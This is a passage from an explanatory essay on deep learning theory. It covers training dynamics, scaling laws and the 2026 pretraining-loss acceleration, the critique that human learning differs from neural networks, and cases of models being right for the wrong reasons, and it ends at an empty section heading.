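Both simplifications assume very small steps, but engineers use large ones, and step size affects which solution training reaches. For a loss of ½cw², where c is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If c is less than 2/η, w shrinks towards the minimum, but if c is greater, each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, so each step multiplies w by −0.5 if the curvature is 15 and by −1.5 if it is 25.

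Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that ordinary networks train at this threshold. They trained networks with gradient descent on all the training examples at once and measured the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its steepest-curving direction. The sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there. The loss kept falling, though not at every step. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, training beyond the threshold would have made the loss grow without limit.

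The two-weight example shows how training can recover from growing swings. When the product ab equals 1, the sharpness is a² + b², so it is 2 at the solution a = 1, b = 1 and about 25 at the solution a = 5, b = 0.2. If gradient descent starts near the second solution, at a = 5 and b = 0.21, with a step size of 0.1, the product swings above and below 1 by more each time, reaching about 5 and then −2.8. As it swings, a gets smaller. After about twenty steps, the swings die down and the weights settle near a = 3.57 and b = 0.28, where the sharpness is about 13. With much smaller steps, the weights would have stayed near where they started because of the conservation law.

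Large steps rule out the sharpest solutions, so the step size is part of a network's inductive bias. In 2022 Damian and colleagues gave a general account of this self-stabilisation. By 2025 Cohen and others could model the whole course of full-batch training on realistic networks, for several optimisers, as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature. These quantitative predictions of how the weights move closely match the experiments, and they are probably the best single piece of evidence for learning mechanics.

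Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness in realistic networks rises in the first place. The full account doesn't yet extend to mini-batch training, which nearly everyone uses. Theorists also don't know why avoiding sharp solutions sometimes improves performance on new examples.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Part of Rahimi's complaint about alchemy was that engineers find settings by trial and error. A large language model is too expensive to train many times, so engineers would like to find good settings on a small model and reuse them on the large one. This fails with the usual way of setting up a network, because the best step size gets smaller as the network gets wider.

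The reason is again that small changes add up. An optimiser like Adam changes each weight by roughly the step size, whatever the size of its slope. With a step size of 0.001, the total for a unit with 100 inputs of about 1 each can therefore change by 0.1 in one step. With 10,000 such inputs, the total can change by 10, which would wreck whatever the unit had learned. Dividing the step size for these weights by the width keeps the change the same at any width.

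Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others worked out such rules for every layer. They wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, then asked which powers keep training from exploding or stalling as the width goes to infinity. Every workable choice produces either a lazy network or a rich one. They recommend the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which lets features change as much as they can without blowing up. When they trained language models of several widths under μP, the best step size was nearly the same for all.

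Engineers can use this, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks theory has contributed nothing. But the theory only partly explains why settings transfer. The argument is about infinitely wide networks, while real models have widths much smaller than their number of training examples. Settings transfer in practice because the best values stop changing at quite modest widths, and researchers are still working out why that happens.

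A simpler rule is that plain gradient descent follows nearly the same path if one doubles both the step size and the number of examples in each mini-batch and takes half as many steps. For Adam and similar optimisers, theory suggests multiplying the step size by the square root of two instead. Simon and colleagues' list of open problems includes why Adam works better than plain gradient descent on language models.

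### Simplicity and the random labels

Different networks often reach similar results. Image classifiers with different architectures perform about equally well when they have the same data, computing power and training recipe. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, can produce nearly identical images from the same noise even when their architectures differ. Researchers have also reported that large vision and language models represent things in more similar ways as they improve, though the result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

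If the architecture matters so little, the explanation for good generalisation probably involves the data. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data, but photographs and sentences are far from arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues made the labels arbitrary by randomising them, and a theory has to explain how the same network can memorise those labels yet generalise when trained on the true ones.

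Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that learning theory has long had the tools for an answer. The classical bound charges every classifier the same price, ln|H|. One can charge different prices instead. Before seeing the data, give each classifier h a share P(h), so that the shares add up to at most 1. Then allow h a risk of δ·P(h) that its training score is misleading, where the classical argument allows everyone δ/|H|. The risks still add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ·P(h) and solving for ε gives, with a probability of at least 1 − δ and for every h at once,

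> test error − training error ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With equal shares this is the classical bound. To favour simple classifiers, one can give a share of 2 to the power of −k to each classifier that takes k bits to describe. (The shares add up to no more than the whole as long as no description is the beginning of another.) The bound then depends on how far one can compress the trained network rather than on how many weights it has. With 50,000 images, a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits has a gap of at most about 0.26. At a million bits the bound is 2.6, which is useless.

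No choice of shares gives a useful bound for typical random labels. There are 10 to the power of 50,000 ways to put 50,000 images into ten classes. The classifiers' shares can add up to no more than 1, so a classifier that reproduces a typical random labelling gets a share of about 10 to the power of −50,000 at most. That makes ln(1/P(h)) at least about 115,000 and the bound at least 1.07, which is too high to guarantee anything. The same architecture can therefore have a guarantee when it learns something simple but not when it memorises random labels. Wilson advises keeping a very flexible set of functions and adding a soft preference for the simple ones, rather than shrinking the set.

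This solves the puzzle as Zhang and colleagues posed it, because it drops the assumption that one number must describe every network in H. But it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds simple solutions when complicated ones fit the data equally well. The two-weight case and the edge of stability each suggest part of a mechanism, but neither is general. Simon and colleagues accept that deep learning tends to find simple functions, but they list the right definition of "simple" as an open problem, with program length, circuit size and the overall size of the weights among the candidates.

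The bound remains only a guarantee, and nobody can use it to predict a given network's error. A classifier with a long description may still do well. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier does, even though the noise in its weights makes its description long.

### Scaling laws

Measurements can predict the loss quite well without any guarantee. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, showed that the test loss of language models falls as a power law in three quantities: the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computing ("compute"). In its simplest form the law for compute is

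> loss = A / Cᵅ

where C is the amount of compute and A and α are constants that one fits to measurements. A tenfold increase in C always reduces the loss by the same percentage. Companies can fit the curve on small models and estimate how a large one will do before paying for it.

The compute needed to halve the loss depends heavily on the exponent α. It increases by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is about a thousand for α = 0.1 and about a million for α = 0.05. Yet researchers can only find α by measuring it.

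The two-weight formula suggests that an exponent might come from how quickly the strengths of a task's patterns fall. Suppose a task consists of infinitely many patterns with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each unlearned pattern adds the square of its strength to the error and takes time roughly proportional to 1 over its strength to learn. Once the network has learned the first ten patterns, the remaining error is about 0.095, and after the first hundred it is about 0.01, so ten times as much training cuts the error about tenfold. If the strengths fall more slowly, with the kth equal to 1/k^0.75, ten times as much training cuts the error by a factor of only about 4.6.

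Researchers have not agreed on a list of the patterns in language, let alone on their strengths. Other possible explanations start with the number of dimensions in which the data vary, or with the way networks pack many features into few units. The architecture and the optimiser may also affect the exponent. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can robustly predict exponents in advance in realistic settings, though they see recent progress. They would consider such a prediction the decisive test of any theory of scaling.

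### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should track loss because most of what AI systems can do comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Language models predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This average is called the "log-perplexity".

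*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary on the news site overfeed.news, gives losses of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the right token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%, 40%, and 47%, respectively.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of thirteen models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. Up to February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one year at the new rate.

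A scaling law would not have predicted this acceleration. If compute grows tenfold every year and α is 0.05, a loss of 1 falls more slowly each year, by 0.11 in the first, 0.10 in the second and 0.09 in the third. A sharp acceleration requires a jump in the growth of compute or a change in something the law holds fixed, such as the data or the training method. Learning mechanics, as Simon and colleagues described it two months after the break, does not predict the date or size of such a change.

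The break may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Then, around March 2026, it released a model that its president described as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the break came from releasing accumulated research together, helped by computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but does not claim to know that it is true. It fits the observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the loss had hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

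Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurements. The test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift a per-token average even if the predictions are no better. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against compute instead of dates. A scaling law is a claim about compute, so only that chart could show whether OpenAI moved faster along the old curve or moved to a better one.

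With the compute figures, one could at least measure afterwards how much training methods had improved. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. If a new model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well according to last year's curve, the new methods are about three times as efficient. However, some methods help large models a great deal but hardly help small ones, so even a careful series of small experiments can miss them.

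Learning mechanics is strongest on the loss, which is only part of what people want a theory to explain. Predicting the loss is not the same as predicting what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, noted that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Models also improve without any change in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and found that, at a fixed loss, their scores on a general index of capability still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Later stages of training probably account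 for most of that improvement.

### Objections and replies

Sceptics point out that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that some regularities only became visible at today's scale, and that many more people are now looking, including physicists and neuroscientists. They add that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These replies give a reason to keep trying, but they would be just as plausible if no theory were possible. Work on the edge of stability is a better reply, since ten years ago nobody could have predicted the path of the weights in a realistic network.

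Another objection is that the solvable cases are too simple. A solvable network may have two weights, while a language model may have a trillion, and even the better theories mostly cover plain networks on simple data. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will be slow. For the near future, they hope for a collection of local theories, each useful for one part of the work, as μP already is. A related worry is that equations about weights will never explain a model's goals or personality. Simon and colleagues accept this too, and assign such questions to a "psychology" of networks, which reverse engineering would link to the physics of networks.

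Some critics think the missing piece is a theory of data, and they have good evidence. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with every combination of the public training recipes and public data sets of 2019 to 2025. Better recipes cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and better data by a factor of 12. Their runs were tiny by current standards, and they scored the models on fairly easy tests. Still, if data matter this much, a theory that treats them as random numbers with a few convenient properties leaves out the larger factor. Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary and count the structure of natural data among their own open problems. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes their project much bigger, since a theory of natural data would have to cover much of what is regular in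 language and in the visible world.

The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do, so there is no point in trying. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that a breakthrough is more likely to come from experts working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. Events since then have weakened the second answer most. AI has produced major results in mathematics, and OpenAI's post, as overfeed.news reports, says that a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

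An AI system could improve pretraining without producing a theory of it, though. It could find better optimisers and data mixtures as people have so far, by trying many things and keeping what works. Engineering would then get even further ahead of theory, and Rahimi's complaint would apply to the AI systems as well. The third answer is more convincing. People can't use an explanation of training to judge a new model unless they can follow it themselves, whereas a proof that only a machine can follow may still settle whether a theorem is true, since another machine can check it.

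## The view that people learn by explaining and networks by matching patterns

A complete theory of training would not answer the second complaint, from cognitive science, that networks learn the wrong kind of thing. Lake and colleagues made the fullest case for this objection in a 2016 preprint and a 2017 journal article. They argue that people learn mainly by building causal models, much as scientists try to explain nature and not only predict it.

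Lake and colleagues base their argument partly on how much people learn from a single example. Someone who sees one picture of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can recognize others of its kind, sketch new versions, and identify its parts and how they fit together. Lake and colleagues attribute this to several abilities. Infants have an intuitive physics, which is an understanding of how objects behave, and an intuitive psychology, which is an understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. People later learn causal models of new subjects. They learn these quickly because they build new ideas from parts they already have (compositionality) and use earlier learning to form expectations about new things (learning-to-learn).

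The critique by Lake and colleagues is more modest than the slogan that people explain and networks match patterns. They criticize the large image-classifying and game-playing networks of their time, but they want to build on those networks and grant that networks can build models. They say some network research of the 1980s was closer to model-building than to pattern recognition. They take no position on whether the ingredients are innate or learned, and they don't object to engineers who don't care whether a machine thinks like a person. They also concede that machines beat people at searching through financial or weather data, and that people learn logarithms and derivatives slowly.

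### Frostbite

The critique's most striking case is Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player has to build an igloo before time runs out by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Fish are worth extra points, while falling into the water or meeting a polar bear is fatal. Once the igloo is finished, the player must reach it safely.

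In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which they trained from scratch on each of 49 Atari games. It reached human level or better on 29 of them. The network takes in the pixels on the screen and, for each possible action, estimates the total score that will follow if the player takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The program then picks the action with the highest estimate. This method is called "model-free" because it doesn't have to represent how actions change the game, such as what a jump in Frostbite will do to an ice floe or the igloo.

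Frostbite was one of the DQN's failures. The DQN trained on 200 million frames, or 924 hours of play, and went over each frame about eight more times, but it scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. By the time of the critique, improved versions had reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, so Lake and colleagues focused more on how slowly the networks learn. Two of them, Ullman and Tenenbaum, also tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube.

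| Player | Practice | Score as % of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | 1.5 |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10 |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | under 3.5 |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19 |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46 |
| Ullman | about 5 minutes | 81 |
| Ullman | 15 minutes | 180 |
| Tenenbaum | about 5 minutes | 94 |
| Tenenbaum | at most 20 minutes | 155 |

This was an informal test with two players who knew what they hoped to find. Their figures come from single sessions, while the professional's is an average of thirty. But these limitations could not explain a gap between minutes and hundreds of hours.

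Lake and colleagues also list goals that a Frostbite player could be given without changing the game. The player could try to get the lowest score, come as close as possible to 300 points without going over, catch the most fish, touch every floe exactly once, die as quickly as possible, or beat a friend narrowly enough not to embarrass them. The researchers expect a competent player to adapt with little or no practice, and a DQN to need retraining.

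The reason is that each of the network's estimates combines points from different sources. Suppose that in one position it estimates 400 points for jumping left and 250 for jumping right. The 400 includes points from both fish and floes, so nobody could tell from the two numbers which jump leads to more fish. A player who knows what fish, floes and birds do can work out a new plan. Lake and colleagues did not test people or networks on the altered goals, and they call their claim about people a conjecture.

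### Captions that miss the event

Lake and colleagues also ran a captioning network by Karpathy and Fei-Fei on news photographs. It captioned one as a woman riding a horse on a dirt road, another as an aeroplane parked at an airport, and a third as people standing on a beach. The network identified the main objects but missed what was happening.

A parked aeroplane and a crashing one have the same parts. Telling them apart requires thinking about what is holding the plane up and where it is heading, but "parked" is the usual word for a plane near tarmac. Similarly, people on a beach may be standing there or running for their lives, and the difference lies in what they want and fear. Lake and colleagues conclude that the network did not build the right causal model of the scene. The captions illustrate the complaint well, but they are weaker evidence than Frostbite, because three selected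 failures don't show how often the network fails, and a person who had to choose the most likely caption after a very quick look might make some of the same mistakes.

### Concepts as small theories

The idea behind these cases goes back to the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who argued in 1985 that concepts are more like small theories than lists of features. Lake and colleagues borrow two of their examples. In the first, wood and banknotes both burn, yet people connect "flammable" much more closely with wood. A list of features cannot explain the difference, because both things have this feature, but their uses can, since people burn wood for heat and spend banknotes. In the second, having wings, having feathers and being able to fly tend to go together. A learner could just record this correlation, but people also think that wings are for flying. A bird with clipped wings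 still has wings and feathers, so a learner relying on the correlation alone would expect it to fly, while anyone with the small theory would expect it to stay on the ground.

Intuitive physics may work in a similar way. One proposal is that people run a rough simulation in their heads, like the physics software in a computer game. Programs of this kind closely match adults' judgements about whether a tower of wooden blocks will fall. The same simulation could predict what would happen if someone glued two blocks together, replaced one with lead or knocked the table. In 2016 researchers at Facebook trained a network called PhysNet on pictures of towers of two to four blocks. It did as well as people on photographs of real towers and better on computer-generated pictures. However, it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes for the single task of predicting whether a tower would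 fall. Lake and colleagues were not sure whether such a network could become as flexible as people are without simulating objects in three dimensions.

Intuitive psychology raises the same issue. If one person heads for a box and another steps in the way, observers see the second as hindering the first. A simple cue, that anyone who blocks someone else's path is unfriendly, would be enough for this case. But if the box contains something harmful that the first person doesn't know about, blocking the way is kind. If the first person knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, it looks paternalistic. The cue needs another exception for each new story, whereas someone who thinks about goals and beliefs can handle all of them. A beginner at Frostbite can use the same kind of thinking to infer that birds are dangerous from seeing an expert avoid them, without ever touching one.

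### What explaining does for a learner

Psychologists have also studied self-explanation, which means explaining material to oneself while learning it. It differs from reporting why one gave an answer, which people may do badly even when explaining helps them learn. Michelene Chi and colleagues found that self-explanation helped students learning to solve physics problems (1989) and students reading a biology text (1994). In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), Williams and Lombrozo review such studies and note that the benefit is greatest on problems that go beyond the material studied.

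To find out why, they invented two kinds of alien robot, glorps and drents, and showed people four of each. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight robots correctly. Feet sorted all eight, because every glorp had pointed feet and every drent had flat feet. This rule was easy to miss because each robot's feet looked different. One group of 75 people explained why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, while another 75 described each robot. Both groups typed their answers and had 50 seconds per robot.

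Of those who explained, 26 found the foot rule and 14 settled for body shape, compared with 6 and 40 of those who described. The explainers were also better at sorting new robots with feet they had not seen before. The describers mentioned feet more often, so the explainers did not do better by paying more attention to feet. The describers tended to write "triangular feet", while the explainers were more likely to write "pointy feet".

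A prompt to explain might simply have been a hint that there was a rule to find, so in a second experiment Williams and Lombrozo told everyone that they would have to sort robots later. The comparison group thought aloud instead of describing. Of the 120 people who explained, 48 found the foot rule, compared with 16 of the 120 who thought aloud.

These results fit awkwardly with the contrast between explaining and matching patterns. The robots were made up, and the materials include no reason for a glorp to have pointed feet, so the explainers had no causal mechanism to discover. Williams and Lombrozo think that explaining something means showing that it belongs to a general pattern. On this account, people who try to explain look for a pattern that covers every case and are less likely to stop at one that covers most, so explaining is a way of finding better patterns. The robot experiments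 support the view that explaining helps people generalise, but they provide little evidence about whether people do so by building causal models.

Explaining might help people come up with the right hypothesis, or judge it once they have it. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* separated these two steps in another category-learning task and found that explaining makes people more likely to come up with the right hypothesis.

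Prompting learners to explain has a moderate benefit on average. A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues combined 69 measured effects and found an average effect size of g = 0.55, which means that prompted learners scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average than those in the comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of those in the comparison groups. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports that the effect was 0.79 for studying a text and 0.48 for solving problems. Prompts to explain had an effect of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for prompts to justify something. In mathematics, prompting improves results on tests given immediately afterwards, but there is much less evidence that it works in ordinary classrooms or that the gains last.

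Explaining can also mislead. In the first robot experiment, the people who had described the robots were better at recognising most of those they had studied. Later experiments found the more serious problem that people who explain look for broad patterns and so learn less well when a pattern has exceptions. Ignoring exceptions is useful if they are noise, but it does harm when people need to learn them too.

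### Learning what a cup is from one example

AI researchers had tried to program this kind of learning long before the critique. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe a method that learns a concept from a single example by first proving that it is one. Their illustration, which they adapted from earlier work by Patrick Winston and others, is a program that has to recognise cups by sight. It starts with a definition of what a cup is for and some rules about objects:

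> A cup is liftable, stable and an open vessel. Anything light with a handle is liftable. Anything with a flat bottom is stable. Anything with a hollow that points upward is an open vessel.

The program then sees one cup, which is red, light and owned by Edgar, and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow. It first proves that this object is a cup by showing that it is liftable because it is light and has a handle, stable because its bottom is flat, and an open vessel because of its hollow. It then keeps only the features used in the proof, which leaves out the colour and the owner, and replaces this particular object with "any object". The new rule is that anything light with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup.

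A program that only compares examples could not have done this. Each of the cup's six features might or might not be necessary, so 2⁶ = 64 rules of the form "a cup must have these features" fit the one example. To choose between them, the program would need more examples or a built-in preference. Mitchell and colleagues stress that their method can also justify the rule it chooses, because the rule follows from the theory.

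The method can even find features that nobody listed. In another example, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another from a single example, a box on an end table. Under its theory, the upper object should be lighter, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 units by default. From these premises the program derives the rule that an object is safe on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. A program looking for similarities would have to try many simpler, irrelevant features before it reached that product.

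But the rules are only as good as the theory. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, describe a small pail with a suitcase handle arching over the top. It passes every test in the cup rule, but anyone holding it by the handle cannot drink from it because their hand is in the way. Adding "one can drink from it" to the definition doesn't solve the problem, because the rules treat lifting and drinking as separate requirements, when the handle that allows one can prevent the other. A program that checked every such interaction would be far too slow. DeJong and Mooney suggest that the program be allowed to make the mistake and then go back through its proof to find the step that caused it.

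More often, nobody has a good enough theory to start with. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no theory of economics can prove that a given share had to double in price, though even a weak one suggests that the company's cash matters more than its president's middle initial. The rules of chess in principle settle whether any move is good, but the proof would be impossibly long. A theory can also contradict itself. If the program is given an end table's volume and density, it may calculate a weight that differs from its default of 5 units.

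Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that everything the method learns already follows from the rules it was given. In principle, it could derive every possible design for a cup from those rules without an example. The example only shows which design is worth deriving. Such learning can still be useful, just as someone who knows the rules of chess still has a lot to learn about playing it. But the method needs someone to supply a theory of the task, which nobody could do for most real tasks.

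### A letter as a small program

In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum presented Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. Its explanations only have to be probable, not proved, and it learns much of its background theory from data. They tested it on handwritten characters, the critique's remaining case, using their Omniglot collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems.

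BPL represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The program says how many strokes to make, which simple movements each stroke consists of, and where each stroke begins in relation to the earlier ones. A capital T, for example, could be a horizontal stroke followed by a downward stroke that starts partway along it. In a plus sign, the downward stroke starts above the horizontal one instead. Running the program produces one drawing of the character, with a slightly unsteady hand, and running it again produces a slightly different drawing. For a single drawing, the model multiplies three probabilities:

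> P(program, movement, image) = P(program) × P(movement | program) × P(image | movement)

The first factor is how plausible the program is as a character, judging by characters from other alphabets. The second is how likely someone following the program is to make these exact pen movements, and the third is how likely those movements are to leave this pattern of ink. To learn a new character from one image, BPL searches for programs that make the product of these three factors large.

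This favours simple explanations. One could also read the T as three strokes, with the crossbar drawn in two halves. If an extra stroke made a program a hundred times less probable, BPL would score the three-stroke reading higher only if it fitted the ink more than a hundred times better.

In the main test, people and machines saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among drawings of 20 different characters from the same alphabet. BPL did this by refitting its best programs for the first image to each of the 20 drawings and choosing the one they explained best. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with the 95% expected from guessing. The table gives the machines' error rates, in per cent, after they had learned from 30 other alphabets or from one of two different sets of five.

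| Learner | Error after 30 alphabets | Error after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| BPL without learning-to-learn | 11.0 | not given |
| BPL with only one stroke per character | 14.0 | not given |
| Convolutional network | 13.5 | 24.0 and 22.3 |
| Network designed for this one-example task | 8.0 | not given |

A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, applies the same small filters across the whole picture. With less background training, its error rate rose to almost a quarter, while BPL's hardly changed. BPL's ability to combine parts may explain the difference, since a version that had to treat each character as a single stroke did no better than the ordinary network.

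BPL could also draw characters, which a network trained only to classify them cannot do. Lake and colleagues asked judges to tell BPL's new drawings of a character from drawings by people, and the judges were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When BPL and people made up new characters in the style of a foreign alphabet, the judges were right 49% of the time. They were right 59% of the time when they watched films of the characters being drawn.

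The comparison was not quite even, though. For the background alphabets, BPL learned from recordings of the pen movements as well as from the images, while the networks had only the images. Researchers had also built into BPL the idea that characters consist of strokes. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing how the data were produced, but it leaves open whether a network could have learned the same thing from the same recordings.

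### Where the prior knowledge comes from

A reviewer of the critique made a similar objection to the characters and Frostbite cases. People come to a new game after years of seeing objects fall, watching other people and playing other games, while the DQN starts from nothing. The reviewer suggested that the two are solving different tasks, rather than the same task in different ways. Lake and colleagues agree and say this restates their own point, that people never start from scratch and that a machine meant to learn like a person must also be able to use rich prior knowledge.

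If so, one could try giving networks more experience first. One program of the time learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks and then went on to new games. It needed one or two million frames to reach scores that would otherwise have taken four or five million, which cut practice from about 20 hours to between five and nine. Lake and colleagues informally estimated that people needed only a few minutes. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played 100 million games or more against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his lifetime. Lake and colleagues doubted that AlphaGo could adapt, as a skilled player can, to a board with holes in it or to a version of the game in which the first capture wins.

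Defenders of deep learning also argued that evolution gave the human brain its own enormous pre-training, and that networks might catch up with enough data, varied tasks and computing power. Lake and colleagues thought this worth exploring but weren't sure it was realistic. They argued that evolution could change the brain's structure, while gradient descent only adjusts the weights of an architecture that people have chosen, and so might be unable to build the right representations from scratch with any amount of data. Companies have since trained networks on far more data than anyone used in 2016, so this doubt can now be tested.

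Lake and colleagues added that their main claim would still hold if a network acquired intuitive physics or causal models from a huge amount of training, because it would then have the ingredients they had asked for. This fits their refusal to say where the ingredients come from, but it also makes their critique harder to refute. A network that learned to play the video game Frostbite in ten minutes would count against the critique only if someone could show, by some means other than its score, that it had no model of the game.

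## Networks that were right for the wrong reasons

When a network captions a plane crash as a parked aeroplane, anyone who looks at the photograph can see the mistake. A right answer reached for a bad reason is harder to notice, because it scores as well as one reached for a good reason. People who think it matters that networks' answers don't come with explanations usually cite four such cases, involving pneumonia patients, huskies, horses and chest X-rays. In three of the four, the model shown to have the fault was simpler than a deep network.

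### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large medical project from the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

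The project also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors he asked thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a program that used this pattern to decide admissions might send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

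Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowers risk, though nobody ever saw the rule in the network. Caruana later said they were "pretty sure" it had. The inference is plausible because logistic regression learned the same rule.

The researchers rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned besides the asthma rule. They could have dealt with that rule alone, for example by retraining the network without asthmatics. But if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially good care, the network might have rated them low-risk as well. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, where they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

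Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old data sets, of 14,199 patients. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the old networks, and people could read its curves. It had learned the asthma pattern and also gave a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease. The rule-learning program had missed the chest-pain pattern. These findings make the original caution look reasonable, though they don't show what the network had learned.

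The asthma pattern was real in the data, and Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths would be right to use it. It misleads only someone asking what would happen if asthmatics stayed at home, which requires a causal model to answer. Testing the network at another hospital would probably not have exposed the problem if that hospital also rushed asthmatics into intensive care.

### A husky in the snow

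In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They wanted to know whether people could spot a faulty model with the help of their method, LIME, which marks the parts of an input that mattered most for one prediction. They picked twenty photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On sixty more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

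Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf with no snow. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture had mattered to the classifier, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group that only looked at the pictures for longer, but the change is large.

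The husky example is weak evidence of what networks learn by themselves. The same paper has a better example, though it doesn't involve a network either. A standard set of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism contains giveaways such as author names and message headers. A classifier trained on these posts scored 94.0% on other posts from the set but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A classifier trained with many of the giveaways removed scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Someone choosing by the usual test, accuracy on other posts from the same set, would have picked the first classifier even though it did worse on the web pages.

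### The horse and the photographer's tag

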